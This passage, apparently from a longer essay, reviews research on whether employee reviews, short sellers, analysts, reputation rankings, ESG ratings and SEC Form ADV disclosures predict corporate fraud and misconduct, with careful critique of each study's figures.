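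The fall in ratings during the misconduct was uneven. Ratings dropped by 1.89 standard deviations among employees in the state where the firm was headquartered, but rose by 0.45 elsewhere. Ratings from reviewers over 30 fell by 0.75, while those from younger reviewers rose by 0.16. Zhou and Makridis think that older staff and those near headquarters are more likely to hold senior posts and to know what is going on. Staff elsewhere may see only a firm that is hiring and investing, as firms with false accounts tend to do.

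The change in ratings after the announcement fits this explanation. Ratings fell by 1.57 standard deviations among employees with less than a year's service, who were less likely to have known already, and by 0.31 among the others.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of a little over one star, which is plausible on a five-star scale, a fall of 1.89 standard deviations means that headquarters staff lowered their ratings by more than two stars. An average that extreme probably comes from a few unusual firms. The difference between age groups is only weakly significant.

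Still, if the pattern is even roughly right, it matters a good deal which employees one asks. An average over all employees mixes the few who know something with the many who don't, and here the two groups' opinions moved in opposite directions. The plain average Glassdoor rating was almost the same for firms with an enforcement release (3.26 stars) as for other firms (3.32).

### Eleven out of thirteen

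Zhou and Makridis then built two models to predict misconduct. One used only financial data, and the other added employees' ratings of careers, benefits, leadership and work-life balance. For each of the four, they included the average rating and how much employees disagreed. Each observation covered one firm for one quarter, and both models flagged any observation with an above-average predicted risk.

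| | Financial data only | With employee ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct quarters flagged | 8 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Clean quarters flagged | 891 of 5,356 | 954 of 5,217 |
| Hit rate | 61.5% | 84.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 1.1% |

The second model flagged 965 quarters and caught 11 of the 13 with misconduct, a hit rate of 84.6%, but about 99% of its flags were wrong. It caught three more misconduct quarters than the first model. A two-year fraud covers eight quarters, so all 13 misconduct quarters could come from two or three firms, and the three extra hits from a single one.

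Zhou and Makridis also tested the model on the same quarters they had used to build it. With eight extra variables and only 13 cases to explain, a model will fit better even if the new variables are random numbers. The fraud model of Bao and colleagues lost over a third of its top-ranked hits after a much subtler overlap between training and test data came to light. This table therefore doesn't show how well employee ratings would perform on new firms.

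The same two researchers, Makridis and Zhou, give very different figures in a summary, *Firm Reputation Following Accounting Frauds*. They write that they could predict about 4% of misconduct cases from standard financial data and 37% with the ratings. The gap between 37% and 84.6% suggests the result depends heavily on the choice of sample or cut-off. The 2019 paper is more cautious in its advice, warning that people can manipulate ratings and choose when to post them, and it does not recommend that regulators monitor Glassdoor closely.

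### Weighing the words

The strongest of the three studies is *Tone at the Bottom* (*Management Science*, 2022), in which Campbell and Shang analyzed the comments in employee reviews and used later violations to determine which words mattered. They used reviews of more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016, with a vocabulary of over 11,500 words, according to Wadds' blog post about the research, *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*.

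Campbell and Shang measure misconduct with Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties published by the watchdog group Good Jobs First. It covers 67 kinds of offence, from accounting fraud and bribery to unpaid wages, unsafe mines and breaches of privacy. This range is much broader than that of enforcement releases, so they have far more cases to learn from. Ordinary employees also experience many of these offences directly.

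A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the method works. "Unethical" appears six times per 100,000 words in reviews of firms that go on to break the law and twice per 100,000 in reviews of similar firms that do not, so it gets a large positive weight. "Saturday" appears 30 times per 100,000 words in the first group and 25 in the second, so it gets a small positive weight. "Office" is equally common in both groups and gets a weight of zero. The computer sets these weights without any information about what the words mean or which of them sound suspicious. A firm's score is the sum of its word frequencies, each multiplied by the word's weight.

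Campbell and Shang scored the pros, the cons and the advice to management separately. Some of the heavily weighted words are obvious, such as "unethical", "harass" and "danger". Others describe pay, working hours or pressure from above. A few are less obvious, such as "Thanksgiving", a holiday on which some employees had to work.

They then tested whether adding these scores improved a model that already included the star ratings, past violations, press coverage, industry, size, debt and profitability. They split the data at random into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, until each part had served as the test. They repeated this five times with new splits.

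| Firms to identify | AUC with review text | AUC without it | Is the difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat violators | 81.7% | 80.0% | Yes |
| Repeat violators, offences highly visible to staff | 84.2% | 82.0% | Yes |
| Criminal violators | 80.7% | 78.7% | No |

The gain for repeat violators is real but small. With the text, the model ranks about 17 more pairs of firms correctly in every 1,000. Criminal violations occurred in less than 1% of firm-years, so a two-point gain there could easily be chance. These tests also hold out a random share of the data rather than a later period, so they do not show whether words that identified violators in the 2010s would still do so now.

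Campbell and Shang also calculated how much each variable contributed to the model's predictions. For repeat violators, a firm's past violations were the strongest single variable, at 23.2%. The three text scores together contributed just as much, and the overall star rating only 4.5%. For criminal violations, industry and size mattered most. Removing the text scores lowers the model's AUC by only 1.7 points, because the firm's industry, size and record provide much of the same information.

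Review text helps most in predicting violations at firms with little or no record of them. Campbell and Shang took firms with no violations from 2008 to 2011 and compared those that had violations in at least two of the next six years with those that stayed clean. The future offenders' text scores rose through 2012, while the clean firms' scores drifted down. This is closer to predicting misconduct before it happens than anything in the other two studies, though the offences may have begun well before a regulator penalised them. Higher text scores also preceded whistleblower complaints.

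### Four or five stars for Wells Fargo

In 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo admitted that its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened about two million accounts customers had not asked for. It had dismissed some 5,300 people over this. Ji and colleagues open their study with the case as an example of a bad corporate culture that leads to fraud. One might expect the staff to have rated that culture poorly.

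Campbell and Shang looked up some of the employees' reviews. In 2012, a year before the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the bank's sales practices, one reviewer complained of low pay and micromanagement, called the reporting of results to management unethical, and added that "everyone lies about their numbers". Another mentioned high sales goals and said that even tellers had to sell. A third saw no drawbacks personally but acknowledged that some sales goals were hard to reach.

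All three reviewers gave the bank four or five stars, both overall and for "culture and values". They liked the career prospects, the clean offices and the paid holidays. A regulator who looked only at their ratings would have thought the bank was healthy.

Campbell and Shang chose these reviews as illustrations, so they do not show what the average employee thought. Unhappy staff may also have left already. According to Quartz's *To know how likely a company is to be investigated*, turnover in the divisions responsible was at least 30% a year between 2011 and 2015 and reached 42% in some years. But the three reviews show that somebody can see dishonest reporting every day, describe it publicly, and still think well of the company.

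The bank's text score followed the scandal fairly well at first. It rose by 2 to 2.5 standard deviations between 2008 and 2013, while the false sales were spreading. It then fell sharply, which Campbell and Shang connect with the reforms that followed the newspaper's report, such as lower sales goals. But according to Quartz's dates, employees kept opening fraudulent accounts until 2015, so the score was falling for up to two years while the fraud continued. Perhaps the score tracks the pressure on staff more closely than the misconduct.

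### Observations and verdicts

Star ratings predict misconduct poorly because they compress everything about a job into one number. The separate category ratings add little. In Campbell and Shang's data, the overall rating has a correlation of 0.83 with the rating for culture and values and 0.84 with the rating for senior management. Employees seem to decide whether they like the place and then fill in all the stars accordingly. The text scores have correlations of −0.13 to −0.18 with the overall rating, which means they share about 3% of their variation with it at most, so the comments contain information that the stars leave out.

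Campbell and Shang suggest that employees often do not connect what they observe with the risk of misconduct. A bank teller under pressure to meet sales targets may regard them as a normal part of the job. It takes experience of many firms, or a model trained on data from many firms, to show that this combination of targets and pressure tends to lead to misconduct.

People mostly pass on insider reputations as verdicts, such as "It's a good company," which are like star ratings. If the Glassdoor evidence carries over to conversation, an outsider would learn more by asking employees how they meet their targets, or what happens to people who miss them, than by asking whether the firm is honest. The model of cascades led to similar advice, but because verdicts don't show how much evidence is behind them. Adding the review text raised AUC by only about two points, so the statistical support for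 preferring observations over verdicts is modest, but the star ratings already in the model had contributed very little.

### Who writes reviews, and who might fake them

People who post reviews are not a random sample of the staff. Gimpl notes that those with strong feelings are more likely to write, that younger employees who are at ease online may be over-represented, and that a promotion or a quarrel with a manager can prompt a review that reflects that event more than the firm. In Zhou and Makridis's data, more than half of the reviewers were between 25 and 39, and fewer than one in eight were over 50. Older employees were the ones who lowered their ratings during misconduct, so relatively few reviews come from the people who may know most about it.

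Glassdoor's rule that readers must contribute helps somewhat, because it brings in people with no particular grievance, but it does not help with employees who have a reason to keep quiet. Ji and colleagues cite earlier research in which firms that misreported their accounts granted more stock options to ordinary staff, apparently to discourage them from reporting the misconduct. An employee whose savings depend on the share price also has a reason not to post a damaging review.

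A few people could shift a firm's rating with fake reviews. Suppose a firm has 11 reviews in a year, the median in 2015, with an average of 3.2 stars. If its personnel department posts three five-star reviews, the average rises to about 3.6. That is a rise of half a standard deviation, which would lower the predicted odds of fraud by about 13% in Ji and colleagues' model. Three one-star reviews from a competitor would lower the average by a similar amount. This example is hypothetical and is not evidence of how often such fakery happens.

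Screening out fake reviews may also remove some of the most informative comments. Kununu, a similar site used mainly in German-speaking countries, screens reviews with an algorithm and then with human staff, who may ask the author to change a passage or provide proof. Gimpl reports that only 85% of the reviews written there appear online. Screening protects firms from invented accusations, but a cautious moderator would query a comment such as "my manager told us to backdate the invoices", and an employee could not prove it.

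### Misconduct, or just a bad place to work?

A low rating may only mean that the pay is poor. Ji and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding a measure of employee benefits to their model, and the link between ratings and fraud barely changed (−0.396). Zhou and Makridis found that during misconduct, ratings of senior leadership fell by 0.52 standard deviations and ratings of culture by 0.42, while ratings of work-life balance fell by only 0.03. If staff had simply been overworked, work-life balance ratings should have fallen further. But ratings of benefits fell by 0.50, which looks more like a complaint about money than a suspicion of fraud. All of these figures come from the same small pool of enforcement cases.

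Campbell and Shang's study only partly separates bad workplaces from illegal conduct, because some practices, such as failing to pay for overtime, both make a firm a bad place to work and break the law. When words like "schedule", "pay" and "favoritism" predict penalties over wages or discrimination, employees are more or less describing the offence. But most staff never see accounting fraud or bribery. For criminal violations, the heavily weighted words were more often about the organisation as a whole, such as "bureaucracy", "opaque" and "compliance", and the text did not reliably improve predictions. Employee reviews therefore appear to be best at revealing misconduct that employees experience or witness.

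### Newer studies

Recent research has mostly applied these methods to other outcomes. *How Employee Voice Informs Firm Valuation* (Bams, Jiao and Piao, 2026) used Campbell and Shang's word-weighting method to help explain the price of insurance against a company defaulting on its debts. Adding this measure and the ratings and tone of the reviews to data on firms' finances increased the share of price variation explained by 2.44 percentage points, again a small but measurable gain over public information.

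Specific worries in employee reviews are also informative about bankruptcy. *Forecasting Corporate Bankruptcy More Accurately* (2026) covers firms that went bankrupt between 2012 and 2022. Reviewers' concerns about their employer's debts and survival helped to explain which firms failed, as did their ratings of its business outlook and the tone and length of their comments. An employee might notice suppliers demanding cash, a problem that may not appear in the accounts until months later.

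Even rare comments can be useful. *Do Employees Have Useful Information About Firms ESG Practices* reports that only 2% of reviews mention environmental matters, while 28% mention how the firm is run. The environmental comments still predicted a firm's later emissions, whether or not the prediction also included a standard commercial rating of the firm's environmental and social record. Averaging over all reviewers would hide this information because so few of them provide it.

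Language models make it easier to search for such comments, because they can detect a description of false reporting even when it contains none of the expected words. When researchers used them to find signs of hostility towards the employer in job reviews, the models' results mostly matched human ratings, but less often for reviews by real people than for synthetic ones.

Debt, bankruptcy and emissions are easier to study than fraud because firms cannot hide them for long. Repeating the fraud tests with newer reviews requires confirmed frauds. SEC actions against public companies have dropped recently, so enforcement releases are likely to supply even fewer than the eight or so firm-years that Ji and colleagues had.

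## Short sellers, analysts and rankings of admired companies

Employees who review their employer on Glassdoor gain nothing by being right, but some professionals have more at stake when they judge a company. A short seller who wrongly suspects a firm usually loses money. An analyst at an investment bank who voices a correct suspicion may lose the bank a client. The executives who fill in *Fortune* magazine's survey of admired companies have little to gain or lose, and the agencies that rate companies for social responsibility seldom suffer much for a mistake.

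### How a short sale works

To sell short, a trader borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. Suppose she borrows 100 shares and sells them at $50 each, for $5,000. If the price falls to $30, she can replace the shares for $3,000 and keep $2,000, minus a borrowing fee. If the price rises to $120, replacing them costs $12,000 and she loses $7,000. Someone who bought the shares at $50 could lose at most $5,000, but a short seller's losses have no upper limit.

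This makes short selling an expensive way to express a doubt. But a short sale is a bet on the share price, and a company can be overpriced without being dishonest. A short seller who is right about a fraud can also run out of money if the price keeps rising. And some traders short shares without having any opinion of the company. For example, a trader who owns a company's convertible bonds, which can be exchanged for shares, may short the shares to offset part of the risk.

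### Short selling before a fraud comes out

Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that the SEC later disciplined for misrepresenting their accounts. *Short interest* is the share of a company's stock that traders have sold short and not yet bought back. Traders short some kinds of stock more than others whatever the state of the accounts, so Karpoff and Lou estimated each company's normal short interest in a given month from characteristics such as its size, recent returns and share price relative to book value. They subtracted this estimate from the actual figure to get *abnormal short interest*. If traders have shorted 5% of a company's shares and 3% is normal for similar companies, its abnormal short interest is two percentage points.

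Abnormal short interest rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misrepresentation, and it rose most when the misconduct was severe. The link to severity makes coincidence less likely, because it would be harder to explain if short sellers were only reacting to high share prices.

The typical accounting fraud lasts about two years, so much of the short selling in the nineteen months before discovery probably took place while the accounts were already false. Karpoff and Lou write that short sellers "anticipate the eventual discovery" of misconduct, which is a lesser achievement than predicting the misconduct itself.

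They also found that misconduct came to light faster when short selling was heavier. Short sellers may prefer frauds that are about to collapse, or they may help to expose them by passing on what they know. If they do help, short interest looks like a better predictor than it is, because misconduct at heavily shorted firms is more likely to be detected. Suspicion made Arthur Andersen's clients look unusually fraudulent in the same way.

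The 19-month pattern describes guilty companies, but someone looking at a heavily shorted company today needs to know how often such companies are guilty. Walker's base rate of about 7 known frauds in every 1,000 firm-years limits how high that share can be. If an investigator flagged the 100 firm-years with the highest abnormal short interest and caught all seven frauds, the other 93 would still involve companies with no enforcement release. If the 100 included three of the seven, the other 97 would involve companies with no known fraud. The likelihood ratio would then be about 4.4, close to that of the Glassdoor model, which had the advantage of being tested in-sample. Most of the 97 would be heavily shorted just because the shares were expensive, the company was badly run or the short position was useful for hedging.

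### When short sellers go public

Short interest doesn't show who is betting against a company or why. Activist short sellers publish their reasons, usually in a report released after they take a position. In 2014 one of them, Gotham City Research, accused the Spanish wifi company Gowex of inventing its business, and the chief executive confessed almost immediately.

Companies very rarely admit to what short sellers allege. Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, collected 351 reports on companies listed in the United States, published by 25 repeat short sellers between 1996 and 2018. Of these reports, 54% alleged securities fraud. Companies responded to only 31% of the 351 reports, mostly with a denial, and none simply admitted the allegations.

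Companies that did not respond to a report had fewer bad outcomes afterwards than those that did. Their share prices had also fallen less, so many of them may have been ignoring accusations that nobody else took seriously. The most worrying response was to hire outside lawyers to investigate, which companies did after 4% of reports. These companies were significantly more likely than others that responded to receive an enforcement release or to lose their stock-exchange listing. Directors have a duty to investigate credible warning signs, and such investigations are costly, so they probably order them mainly when they have doubts of their own.

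A company's denial is weak evidence of innocence. When Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud in an August 2019 report, its shares fell 11% in a day. The company denied the accusation and the price recovered. But the SEC kept investigating, found securities violations related to issues in the report, and settled with General Electric for $200 million in December 2020.

Appel and Fos (2023), in *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds*, checked how often such accusations were later confirmed. They collected 323 campaigns that 53 hedge funds ran under their own names between 1996 and 2019. For the campaigns covered by a commercial database, they searched later news and financial reports for confirmation. They excluded campaigns in which the fund had said only that a stock was overpriced. Later events confirmed the accusations in 34% of the campaigns they checked.

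Only 13.5% of the 323 campaigns alleged fraud or accounting problems, so the 34% mostly reflects other kinds of claims. Appel and Fos counted a campaign against the chip company EZchip as a success because Cisco announced a rival product six months after the fund had warned of competition. They also had to make judgment calls, such as scoring the investor Bill Ackman's campaign against Herbalife as a success. Ackman had called Herbalife, which sells nutrition products through a network of distributors, a criminal enterprise and a pyramid scheme. The company later paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled consumers, but the regulator stopped short of calling it a pyramid scheme.

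Campaigns succeeded more often when the accusation was about something that somebody could already check, such as the contents of a company's books. Roughly half of these campaigns succeeded, compared with three in ten of the rest.

Appel and Fos cite a 2019 study by Antonis Kartapanis in which about 30% of short sellers' allegations of fraud were eventually confirmed. That precision is very high for this field, where the best statistical models produce over 100 false alarms for every fraud they catch. How informative an accusation is depends on the share of similar companies that would have been exposed anyway over the same years. If that share was one in 30, an accusation has a likelihood ratio of about 12, and if it was one in ten, about 4. Both ratios somewhat overstate short sellers' ability to detect fraud, because a public accusation attracts lawyers and regulators who would not otherwise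 have looked.

Share prices give an early but unreliable sign of which accusations are true. From 20 trading days before an announcement to 20 days after it, shares fell by 10.8% more than the market would explain in campaigns that later succeeded, and by 6.9% in those that did not. The gap widened to about 25 percentage points after 200 days, but by then some of the events that confirmed the accusations had moved the price.

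### Accusations made for a quick profit

A short seller who plans to publish many reports has a reason to be accurate, because investors will stop listening if she is often wrong. But the economists Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque showed in 1992 that when outsiders cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake, the most profitable strategy is to tell the truth often enough to be believed and to lie some of the time. A trusted firm can likewise get away with occasional careless work when customers see only imperfect reviews.

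The discipline weakens further if the accuser can change names. Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies published between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell after the attacks and then sharply recovered, a pattern he attributes to authors who had bought options that would pay off during the dip. He puts the total mispricing at $20.1 billion. According to his summary of an earlier version, *Short and Distort* on CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), he compared pseudonymous attacks with similar ones under real names, so the pattern is not just the usual effect of bad publicity.

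Critics of the study object that many of the authors studied were not short sellers, and that earnings announcements around the same dates could explain the recoveries. The Japan Times (2022) reported that weeks after Mitts published his analysis in 2018, he contacted Farmland Partners, a property company whose shares had plunged after an anonymous post. He told the newspaper that he wanted to be objective and was not opposed to short selling.

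Other evidence suggests that the problem is limited to some short sellers. Appel and Fos found no rebound after campaigns by hedge funds, which are publicly identified and manage other people's money. In Brendel and Ryans's sample, 56 of the 351 reports were anonymous, but companies' responses and outcomes did not differ noticeably between these and the other reports. However, the sample includes only authors with several reports, so even those using pseudonyms had at least some reputation to protect. Someone who uses a pseudonym only once does not, and neither do many people who pass on a rumour.

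Well-known accusers can mislead too. In June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research and a frequent guest on business television, on 13 counts of securities fraud and acquitted him on four. He made at least $21 million between 2018 and 2023 by moving share prices with his commentary and trading against his own advice, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California's statement *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*. On television, he once called a company a fraud and claimed to have closed only a small part of his bet against it, though he had closed most of it earlier that day. Left said, "I think the jury got it wrong," and hinted at an appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Short Seller Andrew Left Found Guilty of Securities Fraud*, 2026).

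The verdict concerned what Left said about his trades and beliefs, and does not show that the companies he attacked were honest. One of the prosecutors' main examples was a recommendation to buy the chip maker Nvidia. Left told his followers to expect $165 a share, then sold his entire position within two hours at about $150.

A short position is good evidence of sincerity only while the short seller still holds it. Muddy Waters, another activist firm, used to warn readers that it intended to start closing a "substantial majority" of its position once it published a report. After Left's indictment it added "possibly all", as Institutional Investor reports in *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. Readers of a Muddy Waters report learn that the firm expected the price to fall that day, which is much weaker evidence than a long-term bet on the company's guilt.

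*Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) points out that share prices fare very differently after different fraud campaigns, even when the same activist runs them. Knowing who the accuser is therefore isn't enough, because the quality of the evidence seems to vary more than a simple ranking of good and bad short sellers would suggest.

### Enron in the autumn of 2001

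Enron is the best-known case in which analysts and short sellers disagreed. On 16 October 2001 the energy company announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. By the end of the month its share price had more than halved and the SEC had opened a formal investigation. Yet the average analyst recommendation on 31 October was 1.9 on a scale from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (sell), according to Paul Healy and Krishna Palepu's 2003 account of the collapse. The company filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

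The short seller Jim Chanos had started betting against Enron a year earlier, in November 2000. He told Congress in 2002 that he had worked mainly from Enron's public filings. The company was earning about 7% on its capital, less than its cost of capital, and the notes to its accounts described transactions he couldn't make sense of, with partnerships run by one of Enron's executives. Chanos's firm, Kynikos Associates, is also among the hedge funds with the most campaigns in Appel and Fos's sample.

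Chanos also recalled that many of the investment bank analysts he talked to in early 2001 privately conceded that there was no way to analyze Enron, and that buying its shares meant trusting the management. Investors could not have learned this from the published ratings.

### What analysts do before other frauds

In 2003 Paul Griffin studied more than 800 companies whose corrected disclosures had led to lawsuits alleging securities fraud. Analysts reacted most strongly in the month of the correction, which was too late to warn investors. They cut their earnings forecasts that month, and many then stopped covering the company. Short sellers and company insiders had begun to act before the correction.

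Some of the warning signs were in the published accounts. In 2001, Mark Bradshaw, Scott Richardson and Richard Sloan studied *accruals*, the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received in cash. Unusually high accruals tend to come before disappointing profits, but analysts' forecasts did not allow for this. High accruals are also more common at companies that later face SEC action over their accounts.

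Ratings also carry little information if almost every company gets a good one. By the middle of 2000, 74% of American analysts' recommendations were "buy" and only 2% were "sell", according to research by Brad Barber and colleagues. Even if analysts had given every "sell" to a fraudulent company, they could have identified only a small fraction of the frauds.

An analyst who has doubts about a company can quietly stop writing about it. Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien found in 1997 that analysts tend to start covering companies they like and drop those they no longer like. The average of published ratings therefore leaves out many of the most negative opinions. Something similar may happen in conversation, since people who think badly of a company often change the subject.

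### Why analysts hold back

Most of these analysts worked for investment banks, which earned large fees from arranging share issues and mergers for the companies the analysts rated. Until reforms in the early 2000s, a bank could reward analysts directly for helping to win that business. An analyst who published a harsh report also risked losing access to the company's managers and upsetting the bank's investor clients who owned the shares.

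Enron used its investment banking business as leverage over analysts' ratings. In 1998 two Merrill Lynch bankers wrote to the firm's president that Enron had left Merrill out of a share offering because the firm's analyst, John Olson, had given Enron a lukewarm rating. Olson left Merrill that summer, and his successor raised the rating. Merrill denied that Enron had anything to do with Olson's departure.

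Career incentives across the industry also favored optimism. Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik (2003) followed analysts as they moved between more and less prestigious firms. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move up, but among equally accurate analysts, so were the more optimistic ones. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering companies their own bank had taken public.

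In April 2003 ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges over biased research, and to separate their analysts' pay from investment banking. The figures from 2000 and 2001 may therefore make analysts look worse than they are today.

### Do admired companies break the law less?

*Fortune* magazine's annual ranking of admired companies is close to a written record of insider reputation. The magazine asks executives, directors and analysts to score the larger companies in their own industry on qualities such as management, innovation and financial soundness. These respondents compete with the companies they rate or study them for a living. They named Enron the most innovative large company in America every year from 1996 to 2001.

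On average, though, companies with high scores seem to have more reliable accounts. *Does Company Reputation Matter for Financial Reporting Quality?*, a 2012 study by Ying Cao, Linda Myers and Thomas Omer, used the *Fortune* list and found that companies with better reputations were less likely to publish accounts they later had to restate. This fits the simple model in which a firm weighs the gain from cheating against the value of being trusted, since an admired company has more to lose.

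Part of the difference could be due to detection, since people may look less closely at companies they admire. But Cao and colleagues also found that well-regarded companies paid higher audit fees, which suggests that auditors, at least, did not examine them less closely.

For *Why "Good" Firms Do Bad Things* (2010), Yuri Mishina and colleagues followed large American manufacturers from the S&P 500 share index through the 1990s and recorded a wide range of illegal acts, including environmental and competition offences. They found that companies were more likely to break the law when they were doing unusually well compared with their own targets, although much of the earlier research had assumed that companies do so when they are failing. Companies whose shares performed unusually well also broke the law more often, chiefly when the companies were prominent.

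They suggest that success makes managers overconfident and raises the standard they have to meet the following year. In terms of the earlier model, a good reputation gives a company more to lose if it gets caught, but the high expectations that come with it also increase what the company gains by cheating. A company whose shares are priced for 20% growth has more reason to invent a few points of profit than one from which investors expect little.

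These two studies can both be right, because Cao and colleagues measured errors in accounts, while Mishina and colleagues measured illegal acts of many kinds. Being admired is also different from outperforming expectations, although the *Fortune* scores mix admiration with performance. Brad Brown and Susan Perry showed in 1994 that a company's past financial results strongly influence its scores, including those for qualities that have little to do with money. Glassdoor's star ratings have the same weakness. A company's reputation for being "very well run" may therefore mainly reflect its reported profits, which can be untrue if its accounts are false.

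### Social-responsibility ratings as forecasts

Rating agencies also assess how companies treat the environment, their workers and the law. Investors use these ratings to choose shares, and there are enough of them to test against later behavior. Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel tested KLD's environmental ratings of nearly 600 large American companies in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2009). KLD, then the most widely used agency, listed each company's "strengths", such as a recycling program, and "concerns", such as large fines. Chatterji and colleagues compared these with the company's toxic emissions and violations of environmental rules before and after the rating.

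KLD's concerns summarized a company's past behavior fairly well. Companies with more concerns also went on to pollute slightly more and break slightly more rules. The strengths predicted neither pollution nor rule-breaking. KLD could have made better forecasts from data that were already public, so a careful reader of government pollution records could have learned more from them than from the ratings.

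The difference between strengths and concerns makes sense given how companies acquire them. A company can acquire a strength by launching a program or publishing a policy, and a heavy polluter has good reason to do both, while a concern usually requires something to have gone wrong. Insider praise may likewise deserve less weight when it is based on what an organisation says about itself.

Later research suggests that the ratings have not become much better at this. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shiva Rajgopal (2022) found that American funds claiming to invest according to environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria held companies with worse records of complying with labor and environmental law than the same managers' ordinary funds did. The ESG funds chose companies with high ESG scores, which were correlated with how much a company disclosed voluntarily but not with its record of violations.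 The same researchers also studied companies whose chief executives had signed a 2019 statement by the Business Roundtable, a business lobby group, promising to serve workers and communities as well as shareholders. These companies had broken labor and environmental rules more often than others in their industries.

Part of the problem is that the agencies often measure different things. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon found an average correlation of 0.54 between the scores of six agencies. More than half of the disagreement arose because agencies measured the same quality in different ways. An agency that liked a company overall also tended to score it well on individual categories, much as employees do on Glassdoor.

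George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon did find, however, that the average of several agencies' ratings predicted whether later news about a company's social and environmental conduct would be good or bad, though less well when the agencies disagreed. This is an easier test than predicting violations, because most such news isn't about breaking the law. Even a consensus can miss something that a company is actively hiding. On 10 September 2015 the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices named Volkswagen the world's most sustainable car maker. Eight days later the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of programming its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests.

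### The same information, different incentives

Short sellers did best in this comparison, and they are also the ones who lose money when they are wrong. Their financial stake may not explain the result, because they also choose which companies to study and can spend months on one of them. An analyst has to follow an assigned list, and a rating agency covers thousands of companies.

The closest direct comparison of short sellers and analysts is *What Do Short Sellers Know?* (Boehmer, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which used orders for about 1,265 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange between October 2000 and April 2005. Heavily shorted stocks later did worse than others. Days with earnings announcements or new analyst forecasts and recommendations made up 12% of the sample but more than 24% of this underperformance, so short sellers were partly anticipating what companies and analysts would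 say. Their trades still predicted returns after Boehmer and colleagues accounted for what analysts had published, and prices did not recover over the next 60 days. The researchers conclude that short sellers know more than analysts.

The study concerns share prices in general, and fraud can account for only a tiny part of the result. It also measures what analysts published, which may not be what they knew. An analyst who privately distrusted a company but publicly recommended it would appear ignorant of its problems. Short sellers could therefore have done better in the data because they knew more or because they were freer to express their views.

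Isolating the effect of incentives requires comparing people who know about the same things but stand to gain from different answers. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack came fairly close to this in a 1999 study of companies that had recently gone public. Some of the analysts recommending these companies' shares worked for the bank that had managed the sale, and others worked elsewhere. The bank's analysts should have known the company better, since their bank had just examined its accounts, but the shares they recommended did worse over the following year than those recommended by analysts at other firms.

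Merrill Lynch's internal emails, which the New York attorney general obtained in 2002, allow an even closer comparison, because the same analysts expressed a private and a public opinion at the same time and with the same information. The bank's internet analysts publicly gave one stock a high rating but shared their accurate opinion, that it was a "piece of junk", only with colleagues. The bank settled the case for $100 million.

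## Regulators' records and risk scores compared with public comments

Anyone trying to predict whether a firm will break the rules can check its past violations in the penalties, court judgments and inspection results that regulators publish. Insider opinion is worth collecting only if it improves on this record, which is hard to do. In the Glassdoor models, a company's past violations were the strongest single predictor of repeat violations.

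### The form that investment managers file

American firms that manage other people's money must register with the SEC once they reach a certain size, and file Form ADV at least once a year. In the early 2000s this applied to firms with more than $25 million under management and at least 15 American clients. On the form, the firm answers 24 questions about past crimes, regulatory penalties and court judgments, including those of its employees and sister companies. It also describes its owners, clients and conflicts of interest.

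In *Finding Bernie Madoff* (2011), Dimmock and Gerken tested whether these forms predict fraud. They published the final version, with the same main results, as *Predicting fraud by investment managers* (2012). They collected every form that 13,853 firms filed between August 2001 and July 2006, covering 53,994 firm-years. They searched SEC legal filings up to July 2010 for frauds against the firms' own clients, and dated each fraud to the years in which it took place. Fraud occurred in 517 firm-years, just under 1%.

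| What the firm disclosed | Firm-years with fraud | Firm-years without |
|---|---|---|
| Past regulatory violation | 37.8% | 13.2% |
| Past civil judgment or criminal conviction | 15.2% | 4.3% |
| Trades with its clients, or has a stake in what it recommends | 57.4% | 31.9% |
| Employs a broker's representatives | 63.7% | 40.0% |
| Pays others for referring clients | 62.6% | 43.2% |
| Manages mutual funds or similar funds | 31.0% | 11.9% |

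Some of these conflicts of interest also give firms the means to commit fraud. K.W. Brown & Company bought securities without assigning them to an account, waited to see which rose, then kept those and gave its clients the ones that had lost value. It could do this only because it traded through its own brokerage. Fraud was also more common at firms with small accounts, and at firms whose clients, such as pension fund managers, were investing other people's money and so had less reason to watch closely.

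The past violations were often trivial. One hedge fund manager had to report a criminal conviction because an executive at a sister company had been in a bar fight. Fewer than 4% of the firms that reported violations had committed fraud before. Earlier researchers had labeled any fund with a reported violation a "problem" fund, but Dimmock and Gerken found that only six of the 126 managers with that label had an incident of fraud. Violations help predict fraud mainly when combined with the other disclosures.

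Dimmock and Gerken combined the disclosures in a model and set its cut-off so that it flagged 5% of the firm-years without fraud. At that setting, it also flagged 150 of the 517 with fraud, or 29.0%. An investor who avoided the flagged firms would have escaped 41.3% of the money lost. (That figure leaves out the two giant schemes run by Bernie Madoff and Allen Stanford, and caps other extreme losses.)

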